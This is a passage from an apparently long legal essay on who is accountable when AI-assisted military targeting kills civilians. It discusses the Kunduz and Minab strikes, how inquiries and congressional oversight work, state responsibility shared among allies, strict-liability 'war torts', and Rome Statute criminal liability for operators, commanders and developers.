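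Nobody has established how many people died. Opinio Juris cites reports ranging from 14 to 142, and Germany paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people. The first German team reached the site at 12.34 p.m. and found a few destroyed cars and no bodies. Its members came from Klein's own base, and he took part in some of the later interviews.

Germany's federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation in March 2010, questioned Klein and a sergeant as suspects and interviewed two witnesses. He also studied the radio traffic, the video and 164 folders from the defence ministry. He closed the case on 16 April. Under German law, the strike was a war crime only if Klein knew it would cause excessive civilian harm. The prosecutor believed Klein's statement that he had expected none, because the informant's account matched the video and the strike took place in the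 middle of the night, in an insurgent stronghold at least 850 metres from the nearest village. The prosecutor also ruled out murder under ordinary criminal law because he considered the strike lawful under IHL. He treated any breach of the allied force's stricter rules of engagement as irrelevant to that question.

Hanan filed a criminal complaint, and four days later the prosecutor closed the case before anyone had heard him. His lawyer saw the unclassified parts of the file in October. A regional court dismissed Hanan's challenge because the challenge did not discuss enough of the evidence, and Germany's Constitutional Court rejected his constitutional complaint in 2015. The Constitutional Court reasoned that more eyewitnesses could not have changed the result, because nobody doubted that civilians had died and the case depended on what Klein knew.

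Before the European Court could examine the inquiry, it had to decide whether Germany's human rights duties applied. In January 2021, less than four weeks before it ruled on Hanan's case, the Court had held in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* that Russia did not have jurisdiction, in the treaty's sense, over people affected by its bombing and shelling during five days of active hostilities in 2008. The Court said that no state controlled the area or the individuals amid the chaos of battle, but it still found that Russia had to investigate deaths from that period. It took a similar approach to Kunduz. Germany had to investigate because it alone could prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes, Afghan authorities legally could not, and IHL and German law already required an inquiry. Verfassungsblog (2021) emphasised that the Court did not rule on whether the strike was lawful.

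This arrangement let the judges examine an inquiry into an attack without examining the attack itself. The Court narrowed the 2021 limit in July 2025, when it found that Russia had jurisdiction over people affected by its planned military attacks across Ukraine. It is still unclear how far the new approach applies beyond a war of conquest.

The judges held unanimously that Germany's investigation had not violated the right to life, according to the Court's press release in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). The prosecutor had a large body of evidence on the decisive point, Klein's belief. The radio recordings and aircraft images, which nobody at the base could have altered, supported Klein's account. This made his part in the early interviews less damaging, though the Court disapproved of leaving the first site visit to his own unit. The exact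 number of dead did not affect his criminal liability. Hanan had access to the file and to a court that could have reopened the case, and a parliamentary inquiry had provided public scrutiny.

The judgment is reasonable on its own terms, but it mainly addresses whether the state properly handled the question of criminal liability. That left much unresolved for the families. *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case*, by ECCHR, a legal organisation in regular contact with Hanan, reports that many of them still wanted an official apology and were further disappointed when Klein was later promoted to brigadier general.

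### If a program had proposed the tankers

Investigators knew almost immediately that Klein himself had ordered the Kunduz strike. A few identifiable people were beside him when he gave the order, and the pilots' radio recorded the conversation. His information came from one informant and a video feed. The prosecutor could find out whether someone had garbled the informant's words by asking the captain who passed them on.

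If a program had watched the same video and labelled the crowd "probable fighters, 0.91", based on much the same facts that persuaded the prosecutor (the hour, the distance from the nearest village and the number of earlier attacks in the area), Klein could have relied on the label just as sincerely. The criminal case against him would therefore have ended the same way, and probably sooner, because the score would have supported his defence.

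The explanation for Klein's false belief would have been much harder to find. An investigator would have needed to know whether the training data included villagers collecting free fuel at night during Ramadan, who chose 0.9 as a sufficient score, and whether Klein's staff knew what the number meant. The people with the answers might have worked for a company in another country. The corroboration would also have been weaker than it looked, because a label calculated from the video will tend to agree with the video. The informant and the camera at Kunduz were at least separate sources, even though both misled Klein. He could ring the informant again with a new question, but rerunning the program on the same video would have added no new observation.

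A prosecutor who asks only whether the commander intended to harm civilians never has to examine the targeting program. European human rights law offers some basis for requiring a broader investigation. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), on killings by British soldiers in occupied Basra, the European Court of Human Rights said that an effective inquiry had to look beyond the individual soldiers to their instructions, training and supervision. Although no court has yet applied this reasoning to software, it fits the choice of a targeting program and its cut-off well, since both shape what a soldier does much as an instruction would.

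### Where inquiries stop short

A strike based on bad data may prompt neither a safety investigation nor a legal one. The US military opens safety investigations after technical mishaps to find out how equipment performed, but a program that worked as designed has had no mishap. Legal investigations usually begin with an allegation of a serious violation, and the warehouse strike may not look like one if officers describe it as a "technical error". Bo and colleagues warn that complex technology will make it harder to tell a design defect from a user's malice or a state's systemic negligence.

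Armed forces already tend to accept innocent explanations for civilian deaths. In 2021 Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State, and none recorded a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. That same year the US Air Force's inspector general examined the Kabul drone strike that killed ten civilians. He found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law, and called the strike an honest mistake. His inquiry explained how several people came to share a false belief, which a purely criminal inquiry might have left out. But it led to no punishment, and the Pentagon kept most of the report secret.

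An inquiry may also rely too much on the command it is examining. Klein's unit was first at the bomb site, and CENTCOM has held the unreleased Minab report since April. Software adds a less visible dependence, because the engineers who can explain a program are often those who built or tuned it. An investigator from outside the chain of command is only partly independent if the program office supplies every technical answer.

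Even a well-chosen investigator may lack access to the evidence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that suppliers' secrecy makes it hard even for the military to inspect proprietary targeting algorithms for biases that lead to civilians being misidentified. It also cites a 2025 army warning that a battlefield communications system by Palantir and Anduril was a "black box". The army could not tell whether unauthorised people had access to the system's applications and data. The army has apparently reduced the problem, but investigators could not rely on a system with that flaw to prove who had used it on the night of a strike. A contract can prevent some of these problems if it gives investigators the right to copy the model, test it and question the supplier's staff.

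Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) objects to describing that strike as "human error" because a mistake at the end of the targeting cycle may have begun with software earlier on. An investigation that stops at the last person who approved the strike because the technical trail is hard to follow could miss such a cause. The article relies on press reports about the use of Maven and cannot establish that AI affected the Minab target. Its objection applies even if AI played no part, because "human error" does not identify who made the mistake.

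An older inquiry went considerably further. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry examined the operators' decision and training, the aircraft's identification equipment and the software's classification criteria. It found that the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the threat Iraq posed. The board had technical expertise and a strong incentive to investigate, since the dead were British airmen. Foreign civilians harmed in a strike rarely have a state investigating on their behalf with access to the attacker's equipment.

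An inquiry's mandate can exclude the cause of the strike. An officer appointed by a commander to examine a strike can usually question that commander's staff, but has no authority over another agency's database or a purchasing decision in Washington. If the order is to "establish the facts of the strike on 4 May", the investigator may reasonably treat a colonel's earlier change to the system's cut-off as background. The appointing authority should therefore define the inquiry's subject as the decision to strike and everything that contributed to it, including data, testing and procurement.

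Three Democratic senators tried to get around this limit in September. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine two cases. One was Minab, and the other was an interdiction mission that US forces called off after the Pacific special operations command circulated intelligence that allegedly contained false AI-generated information. The senators also wanted to know about any significant undisclosed failures of AI targeting.

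Inspectors general are a good choice because they can follow a problem across offices and into contracts, but their independence is limited. US law lets the defense secretary stop the department's inspector general from investigating sensitive operational plans, although Congress must then receive an explanation. President Trump dismissed the department's previous inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. The senators relied on press reports in their letter requesting that the facts be established, so it adds no evidence about what the software did.

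### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who has worked as a White House lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why ordinary oversight struggles with opaque software combined with military secrecy, which Lewis also warned about. The inner box is the AI system, and the outer box is the national security system that keeps the AI's existence, data and results classified. Each box makes the other harder to open, because an outside computer scientist who might find the fault has no clearance, and a legislator with clearance may not know what to ask.

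In many fields of government, people harmed by a bad decision complain, journalists investigate and courts demand reasons. Deeks argues that secrecy weakens these checks in national security, so others must provide them, including congressional committees, inspectors general, government lawyers, allies and technology companies. She has proposed rules modelled on those for covert action, under which senior officials would approve high-risk uses of AI and inform Congress.

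Her account fits targeting software well, but the two boxes need different remedies. Declassifying a report on Minab would not reveal why a model produced a certain summary, and even a fully explainable model would be little use to outsiders if the explanation stayed secret. Some cases do not require opening the inner box. To learn why an analyst's note never reached the people developing targets, an investigator needs access to two databases and the staff who maintained them, but no expertise in machine learning. An armed force may find it convenient to blame such an administrative failure on the opacity of AI.

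### A crash investigator for air strikes

Bo and colleagues suggest that states consider making technical experts available to investigations and catalogue the ways autonomous weapons fail, so that investigators can separate accidents from violations. They also discuss recorders like those in aircraft. In 2017, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a standing body of experts for civilian software, a "National Algorithms Safety Board" modelled on the US agency that investigates air crashes.

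Under the international rules for civil aviation, an accident investigation aims only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, manufacturers and airlines can join an investigation as "parties" and supply engineers who know the equipment, while the investigating agency keeps control and excludes their lawyers. The same arrangement would give a military board access to people who understand Maven or the language models inside it. It would also let a company influence an inquiry into its own product, a conflict of interest that the research organisation RAND criticised in a 1999 study of the US agency. A military board would therefore need some experts with no ties to the supplier, and it would need to be able to repeat important tests itself.

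A safety review that protects witnesses from punishment encourages them to speak frankly, but it cannot replace a criminal inquiry. A state with grounds to suspect a war crime must investigate it as a crime. The victims' families may also be dissatisfied with a technical report that explains every failure but holds nobody responsible.

The US Air Force already runs two inquiries after serious crashes. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality and uses their statements only to prevent accidents. A separate accident board collects evidence for public release and possible legal action. Both boards can use physical evidence and recordings, but the accident board has to conduct its own interviews.

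That division might suit AI-assisted strikes better than infantry patrols, where most of the evidence is what soldiers remember. Suppose the major tells the safety board that she never opened the warehouse folder because forty other targets were waiting. A prosecutor could not use her statement, but the log would still show a 50-second approval, an unopened folder and the length of the queue. The following week, the safety board could recommend a different screen and a slower pace, while the second inquiry considered whether she, or whoever set the pace, had broken the law. Both inquiries would need the same logs. If the force classified them as safety material, confidentiality meant to protect frank witnesses would shield the force from the second inquiry.

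A board of this kind could also be too slow or too small. At the pace of the Iran campaign, it could not examine every strike, but it could examine those with credible reports of many civilian deaths, plus a random sample of the others. The sample matters because a program may repeat an error in places from which no complaints arrive.

### What Congress can ask

No such board exists for US strikes, so much of the work falls to Congress. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. It makes sense to ask the same officials about both, because an official who speaks only about the software can leave questions about the staff cuts and old files to somebody else.

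Earlier questions show how much the wording matters. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes the March letter in which House Democrats asked what role, if any, AI had in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and "making legal determinations" during the Iran campaign. The question about legal determinations is useful because a program that summarises the law for a busy adviser may influence an approval without proposing a target. But an official can answer a question about AI's "role" by saying that humans make all final decisions, without identifying any of them.

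Officials would find it harder to avoid narrower questions about the Minab strike. Which office had to re-verify a target once its intelligence had passed a certain age? Who received the alerts about old data, and who could dismiss them? Who told CENTCOM's staff whether Maven would detect stale intelligence? An official could identify the positions in public and name the people in a closed session. An investigator could check each answer against a document or log.

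A congressional committee can ask the Defense Intelligence Agency, CENTCOM and Palantir such questions in one inquiry, and it can subpoena those who refuse to answer. A subpoena normally needs the support of the committee's majority, and members who receive classified answers may be unable to share them with the public. A committee cannot convict anyone, and its hearings favor short questions and memorable exchanges over patiently working out who changed a database entry. Its staff would do better to obtain the records before calling the officials.

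## Holding the state and its allies responsible

In July 2014 a Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in July 2025. The judges thought that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They saw no need to decide who had fired it, because Russia was responsible for both its own soldiers and the separatists it controlled.

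The rules for holding a state responsible are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts widely treat them as customary law. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Nobody has to prove intent to harm or any damage unless the obligation requires it. A responsible state owes reparation and, where needed, a guarantee against repetition.

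### Soldiers, contractors and programs

Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, which include every official at every level. The major who approved the warehouse strike and the analyst who asked for a fresh check are both organs. Under Article 7, an official's conduct is still attributed to the state if she exceeded her authority or disobeyed orders. The commission's main example is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that came with it. Spain's government justified the rule in 1898 on the practical ground that, in most cases, nobody could prove whether an agent had acted on orders.

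A claimant must still connect the conduct to the state. This is easy when the weapon is a Tomahawk and only one side in the war has them, but it may be the hardest part of the case when the weapon is an unmarked drone.

Contractors are a harder case. Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as private prison guards. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. A company that sells a targeting program normally exercises no public authority, so Article 5 does not cover it. Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control in a specific operation. If the colonel tells a company engineer to lower the program's cut-off, the engineer's act is the state's. If the engineer lowers it on her own initiative, her act is probably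 not the state's, because Article 7 does not extend to people covered only by Article 8. The state would seldom be excused, however, since its officers used the altered program and failed to check the change.

According to the International Law Commission, a state acts only through what people do or fail to do, so a program's score of 0.84 is not itself an act of the state. The state's acts include adopting the program, setting its cut-off and relying on the score.

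### Boutin's search for the human act

Bérénice Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution also requires a causal link between a person's conduct and the breach. That link may be missing when an operator formally supervises a system but cannot influence the outcome. When the operator has real control, as with a vision aid, the state's responsibility can rest on the operator's conduct. When an air-defence system runs in automatic mode, responsibility rests on the conduct of those who decided to deploy it and set its limits, because having a few seconds to abort an attack gives the operator little control. For software that recommends targets, the relevant conduct may be that of the operator or of the people who adopted the software, depending on how much control the operator had.

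Boutin is right that there is no responsibility gap for states, but the causal test requires more than the commission does. The commission's commentary bases attribution on legal criteria and not merely on factual causality, and an officer who clicks "approve" has acted for her state however little she understood. The test is more useful for an investigator deciding whom to question than for a court deciding whether the state acted.

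Boutin also points out that a state can commit a breach while developing or buying a system, before anyone is harmed, because a breach does not require damage. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to respect and ensure respect for them, and human rights law adds duties to prevent abuses. Boutin derives "compliance-by-design" from these duties and the weapons review in Additional Protocol I. Under this approach, a state must build legal requirements into military AI from the start, test what it buys, and halt or redesign a system that cannot comply. A supplier's secrecy does not excuse the state, because a buyer has a duty to seek the information.

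The duty to ensure respect binds the United States, Israel and Iran, even though the Protocol does not. But the duty is worded very generally, and deriving from it a duty to test a particular program on photographs of aid depots takes several steps of argument. Other governments also seldom learn enough about a purchase to object to it.

### A weapon treated as a state organ

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, considers a weapon that could change its own operating rules beyond limits set by people. No such weapon exists, and many military experts regard the idea as fantasy. If one were built, it might pass its legal review and still attack civilians when a commander used it in conditions like those of its tests. If the state's responsibility depended on the commander's wrongdoing, she might face disciplinary or criminal charges for a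 failure she could not have foreseen. Pacholska therefore suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state and applying the rules for state organs to it. The International Court of Justice defined "agent" very broadly in 1949, though it had people in mind. The proposal would not make the weapon a legal person, but Boutin objects that a similar construction still implies that machines are independent agents.

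The proposal seems unnecessary as long as soldiers field the weapon, and some scholars whom Boutin cites consider attribution straightforward in such cases. The soldiers are organs of the state and deploying the weapon is their conduct. Pacholska accepts that this is enough for attribution under present law. The unfairness also has a simpler answer, since a court can find that the state breached its obligations without anyone punishing the commander, and the breach may lie with the office that tested the weapon. The proposal would also create a new problem, because several IHL rules depend on what the attacker believed, and no court could say whether a machine's belief was honest.

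### When the attacker was honestly wrong

Attribution establishes whose act a strike was, but not whether it was unlawful. The second question is harder, because many IHL duties depend on what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the ban on attacking civilians if it honestly and reasonably mistook them for fighters after taking every feasible precaution. In an example from Pacholska, villagers fleeing an attack at night approach a military base, carrying machetes for protection. The base's AI-enabled defence system marks them as a threat. The villagers ignore lights and loudspeaker warnings, sentries confirm that they seem hostile, and the commander gives the order to fire.

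On one view there is no breach, because "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also read intent or good faith into the rule in official statements. The opposing view relies on the text of Additional Protocol I, which forbids making civilians the object of attack without mentioning a state of mind, and adds "wilfully" only when it defines the corresponding grave breach.

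Pacholska finds the first view defensible but rejects one argument for it, that states often pay victims of mistakes without admitting liability. The United States also paid without admitting liability after its 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, an attack many people consider an obvious violation.

Even on the first view, the excuse is narrow. Russia's probable mistake about MH17 did not help it, because the judges found that nobody had taken measures to identify the target accurately. If the press accounts of Minab are right, the United States would have the same difficulty relying on the excuse, since public satellite images had shown a play area beside the school for years. The dispute matters most when a force checked properly and was still wrong, because the survivors then have a claim under only one reading of the law.

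AI makes it harder to say whether a mistake was reasonable. Whether a commander was sensible to trust a system's score may depend on whether tests had shown it to be reliable for that kind of building. Governments may also blame the technology. UN experts on Yemen, whom Pacholska quotes, complained that investigators for the Saudi-led coalition often attributed civilian deaths to "technical error" without any apparent change in the coalition's procedures.

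### One office knew and another did not

At Minab, an analyst reportedly recognised the school in 2019, but the officers who created the coordinates never saw the analyst's note. Whether "the United States" knew about the school depends on whose knowledge counts. The International Law Commission treats the state as a single entity, which cannot escape responsibility through its internal divisions. The Commission is less definite about knowledge, referring only to the intention or knowledge of "relevant" organs, and which organs are relevant depends on the obligation.

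No court has settled whose knowledge counts as the state's in targeting decisions. If a court pooled what all officials knew, a large state would be treated as knowing every fact in its archives, including those in files that no targeting officer could have found. Counting only the approving officer's knowledge would let a state benefit from not sharing information between its offices.

The better approach is to ask what the state could feasibly have done. The customary duty to verify targets falls on each party to a conflict, so a failure to pass information between offices can be part of the breach. Under this approach, the analyst's note is strong evidence against the state even if nobody at CENTCOM knew of it.

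### One state's file, another's model, a third's missile

Suppose three allies carried out the warehouse strike. State A supplied the folder. One of its ministries was funding the aid organisation and knew about the lease. State B supplied and ran the model, and B's own tests had shown that it confused aid depots with missile stores. State C's major approved the target, and C's forces fired the missile.

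C is responsible if its officers failed to take a feasible precaution, such as asking when anyone had last revised the folder. For A and B, the starting point is Article 16, on aid and assistance. It applies only if C's attack was wrongful, if the assisting state knew the circumstances that made it so, and if the same act would have been wrongful for the assisting state. Under the commission's commentary, the assisting state must also have intended to facilitate the wrongful act. A's targeting staff believed their own folder, so A would probably not be responsible under Article 16. B might not be either, unless it learned that C was acting wrongfully. In Boutin's view, repeated targeting mistakes could make a supporting state aware of such wrongdoing.

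The victims fare worst if C reasonably trusted its allies. C might then have breached no obligation, and if so, A and B would not have assisted a wrongful act. Each state would have relied on another's work, and none would be responsible under Article 16.

Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, proposed fuller rules for injuries to which several states contribute. They wrote in the paper's abstract that existing rules hardly cover such situations, which include joint military activities. The principles were written by scholars and are not binding. Under the October 2019 text, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act shares responsibility if it "knew or should have known" the circumstances. The same test applies to states that act in concert towards agreed goals. This would make it much easier to hold responsible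 both A, which should have known about the lease, and B, which had its test results.

The three contributions are cumulative under the principles, because together they caused a harm that none would have caused alone. Without the folder or the score, nobody would have nominated the warehouse. Unless its contribution was negligible, each responsible state would owe full reparation and could then recover a share from the others. If the loss were $9 million, the victims' state could claim all of it from A but could not collect more than that in total.

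Article 47 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility lets an injured state invoke the responsibility of each state responsible for the same wrongful act, but leaves open whether each owes full compensation. Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining that took place while Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly administered the island. Australia agreed to pay an amount corresponding to the full claim, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed.

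Even under the principles, a state that contributed is responsible only if it breached an obligation of its own or helped another state to breach one. C's reasonable reliance would therefore still protect A and B unless each had breached a separate duty. To find out whether they had, an inquiry would need the following from each of them.

| State | What it would have to disclose | What this would establish |
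|---|---|---|
| A (intelligence) | The folder's history, the ministry's records of the lease, and any warnings sent with the file | Whether A should have known, and whether it told C how old the information was |
| B (model) | The version and settings, the test results on aid depots, earlier error reports, and what B told its allies about them | Whether B knew of the fault and let C rely on the score |
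| C (missile) | The approval record, the warnings it received, its own checks, and the orders in force | Whether C's trust in its allies was reasonable |

C may be unable to disclose its part alone, because intelligence-sharing agreements usually forbid a recipient to pass on an ally's material without consent. The ICJ also will not rule on A's assistance without C's consent if it would first have to decide whether C acted lawfully. Nollkaemper's *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility* describes a growing gap between the law, which increasingly accommodates shared responsibility, and international adjudication. Allies could avoid part of the problem by agreeing before a campaign which records each will keep and hand to a joint inquiry.

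### Proof when the accused state holds the evidence

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and the ICJ never decided that question. It ruled in 1949 that Albania's control of its waters by itself neither proved that Albania knew of the mines nor shifted the burden of proof. But because that control could keep the victim from obtaining direct evidence, the court let Britain rely more freely on inferences, provided they left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the strait closely and had fired towards British warships that May. Naval experts sent to the coast by the court reported that lookouts there would have noticed ships laying mines. The ICJ concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

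A state has a similar advantage over its accusers when it alone holds the logs of a strike. A claimant in the Minab case could use the satellite images, the reported alerts about old intelligence and the analyst's note to argue that the United States must have been able to discover the school. The case for such an inference would be even stronger if the state had deleted records it would normally keep.

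The comparison has limits. The ICJ was reasoning about exclusive control of territory, not of a database. It also declined to draw any conclusion from Britain's refusal, on security grounds, to produce certain naval orders. The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to draw conclusions against a government that stays silent when it alone has the relevant information. Iran also could not simply bring a case over Minab to the ICJ, because the United States withdrew its general consent to that court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

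### War torts

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a way around the problem of proof in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016). An autonomous weapon might do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it on purpose, even though nobody intended it or acted recklessly. Crootof argued that the state should be liable for such serious violations without proof of fault, much as the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for the harm it does. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, whether the act of war that caused it was lawful or unlawful. This wider version suits decision-support systems better, because victims would not have to show that the weapon was autonomous or that software had misled anyone.

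Space law provides a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and received three million.

Falling satellites, however, rarely hurt anyone, while armed forces harm civilians in almost every campaign. Boutin notes that strict liability for military AI would need new rules, which the governments that would owe the most compensation would have to accept. A fixed price for civilian deaths could also look like a fee for permission to cause them, and it would burden a rich state less than a poor one. Claimants would still have to prove which side's weapon caused the harm, often in places that investigators cannot reach. Under present law, though, a state often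 pays nothing for a lawful mistake, which is a good defense of Crootof's proposal against the objection about price.

### Who decided, or who pays

In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner eight years earlier. It paid *ex gratia*, meaning voluntarily rather than as a legal debt, and admitted no responsibility. The families received more money than any officer could have paid, but they learned nothing new from the settlement about who had made which decisions.

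A judgment against a state would declare the strike unlawful and could require changes. It would not settle who made the decision, a question that the law of state responsibility mostly treats as irrelevant. The answer may still emerge during the proceedings, because a government that pleads a reasonable mistake has to explain how the mistake arose, and it cannot credibly guarantee that the mistake won't happen again without finding out what failed. But this depends on the case reaching a court and on the government choosing to defend itself with evidence.

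Strict liability would remove one reason for a government to explain what happened, since it could pay promptly without disclosing its records. Any war torts scheme should therefore require payment regardless of fault while preserving the government's duty to investigate. The government should also publish its findings and give the families a chance to respond.

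## Criminal responsibility of operators, commanders and developers

A claimant can win a case against a state without naming the officer who made the mistake. But a criminal court tries a particular person, and it cannot treat what her colleagues knew as if she knew it.

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has the most detailed rules. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, so the ICC could realistically hear a case about Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction. American personnel are more likely to face a court martial under US military law. The statute is still a useful guide because it separates the act, the contribution to the crime and the state of mind that a prosecutor has to prove.

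### What a prosecutor has to prove

Failures to act are harder to prosecute than acts such as approving a target, ordering a strike or writing a false description. The Rome Statute has no general rule about omissions because its drafters could not agree on one. An official who never corrected a database entry would therefore be difficult to charge, however much the entry mattered.

Under Article 25, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly or "through another person", even if that other person is innocent. If the colonel in the warehouse example had known that aid workers used the building and let the major approve the strike in ignorance, the colonel could be guilty as the perpetrator and the major of nothing. A long chain of innocent people therefore does not protect someone who knows the truth. Article 25 also covers those who order or induce a crime, those who assist "for the purpose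 of facilitating" it, and those who contribute to the crime of a group with a common purpose. Contributors to a group crime must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends the crime.

Under Article 30, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge unless another rule says otherwise. She intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The ICC's appeal judges interpreted the quoted phrase as virtual certainty in the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga's case in 2014. A suspicion that the warehouse might hold civilians would not be enough. The war crimes most relevant to targeting are also defined narrowly, and include intentionally directing an attack at civilians or at a school that is not a military objective, and launching an attack in the knowledge that the civilian harm will be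 clearly excessive.

Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind. Its text does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who carelessly but honestly mistakes a school for a barracks has not intended to attack a school. Believing that a high score from a program makes any attack lawful is a mistake of law, which is generally no excuse.

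Additional Protocol I sets a wider test, under which an attack on civilians is a grave breach if it is committed "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The leading case concerns Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. In 2003 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, meaning that the attacker accepts the possibility of hitting civilians without being certain of it, but not mere negligence. Where a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. The judges also said that the attacker must have known "or should have been aware" of the victim's civilian status, which sounds more like negligence and leaves the lower limit unclear. In 2006 the appeal judges increased Galić's sentence from 20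 years to life.

Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they infer the accused's state of mind from conduct. In the Asser Institute interview on Minab, Marta Bo says that a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff did not at least consciously accept the risk of an unlawful attack.

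That inference is strong for anyone who looked at recent images or dismissed a warning about this building. It is weaker for an officer who saw neither, because someone who never thought about a risk has not consciously accepted it. If commanders set aside a general warning about old files, as CNN's sources allege, their conduct fits recklessness better than the intent the ICC requires.

### Five people and one warehouse

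The analyst who raised a doubt at 02:19 has the best defence of anyone in the warehouse example. Her predecessor, who did not revise the folder for 26 months, contributed more to the deaths. But his failure to revise it was an omission, and he did not know that aid workers had moved in. A prosecutor would fail to prove the required state of mind and might not be able to prove a criminal act either. The result would be different if he had seen the aid markings and deleted them to get the target approved.

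The operator's act, launching the missile, is the easiest to establish. However, she received only coordinates and an order, so prosecutors cannot prove she had the required knowledge. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, obeying an order is a defence only if the accused had a legal duty to obey, the accused did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The operator's order meets the third condition because coordinates alone do not make an order manifestly unlawful.

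The major was the approving commander, and her act and contribution are both clear. Her defence is that she believed the score, and at the ICC that honest belief would probably be a sufficient defence. Under the Galić test, a court would ask whether she recognised a serious risk and accepted it. The answer may depend on whether she opened the tab containing the analyst's comment. Knowing that a score of 0.84 leaves room for error does not prove recklessness, because IHL does not require certainty and every commander accepts some risk of being wrong.

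Even when AI helps to find a target, one commander may know the facts that matter for criminal responsibility. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes an Israeli strike in Gaza in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental audio tool estimated his location from intercepted calls. According to press reports, the military approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. The tool helped to find Biari, but people decided how much civilian harm to accept. If the approving commander heard those warnings, a prosecutor could argue about what he knew without needing to understand the tool. The dispute would be over whether he knew that the harm would be clearly excessive.

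The superior who ordered the system's use knows less about each target but more about the system. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that Lavender was wrong about as many as one person in ten. An officer approving a single target at that error rate is far from virtually certain to attack a civilian. But if a superior orders 50 such strikes and the errors are independent, the chance that every target is a fighter is

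0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about half a per cent. The superior can be almost certain that at least one attack will hit the wrong person, although nobody can say which.

No court has decided whether that kind of knowledge amounts to intent. Saying yes is difficult because almost any long air campaign will kill somebody by mistake, and the law does not treat every general as intending those mistakes. A prosecutor would need more, such as proof that the superior knew of an easy way to reduce the errors and refused to use it. Even then, recklessness would be the more natural description, so the case would probably fail at the ICC for lack of the required state of mind.

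Developers are furthest from the strike. The engineer who proposed the lower cut-off made a real contribution, but she had no particular attack in mind and did not act to help anyone commit a crime, so the purpose required at the ICC could not be proved. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that an assistant know that her act helped a crime. That test would cover an engineer who kept adjusting a program after learning that its users were deliberately attacking civilians. A British military court convicted a supplier with that kind of knowledge in 1946, when it sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied poison gas to the SS and he knew that the SS was killing people with it. An engineer who knows only that her program makes mistakes does not have that kind of knowledge.

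### Why a program is not a subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems to offer a way round these problems. It makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. For military commanders, "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, and the article covers failures to act.

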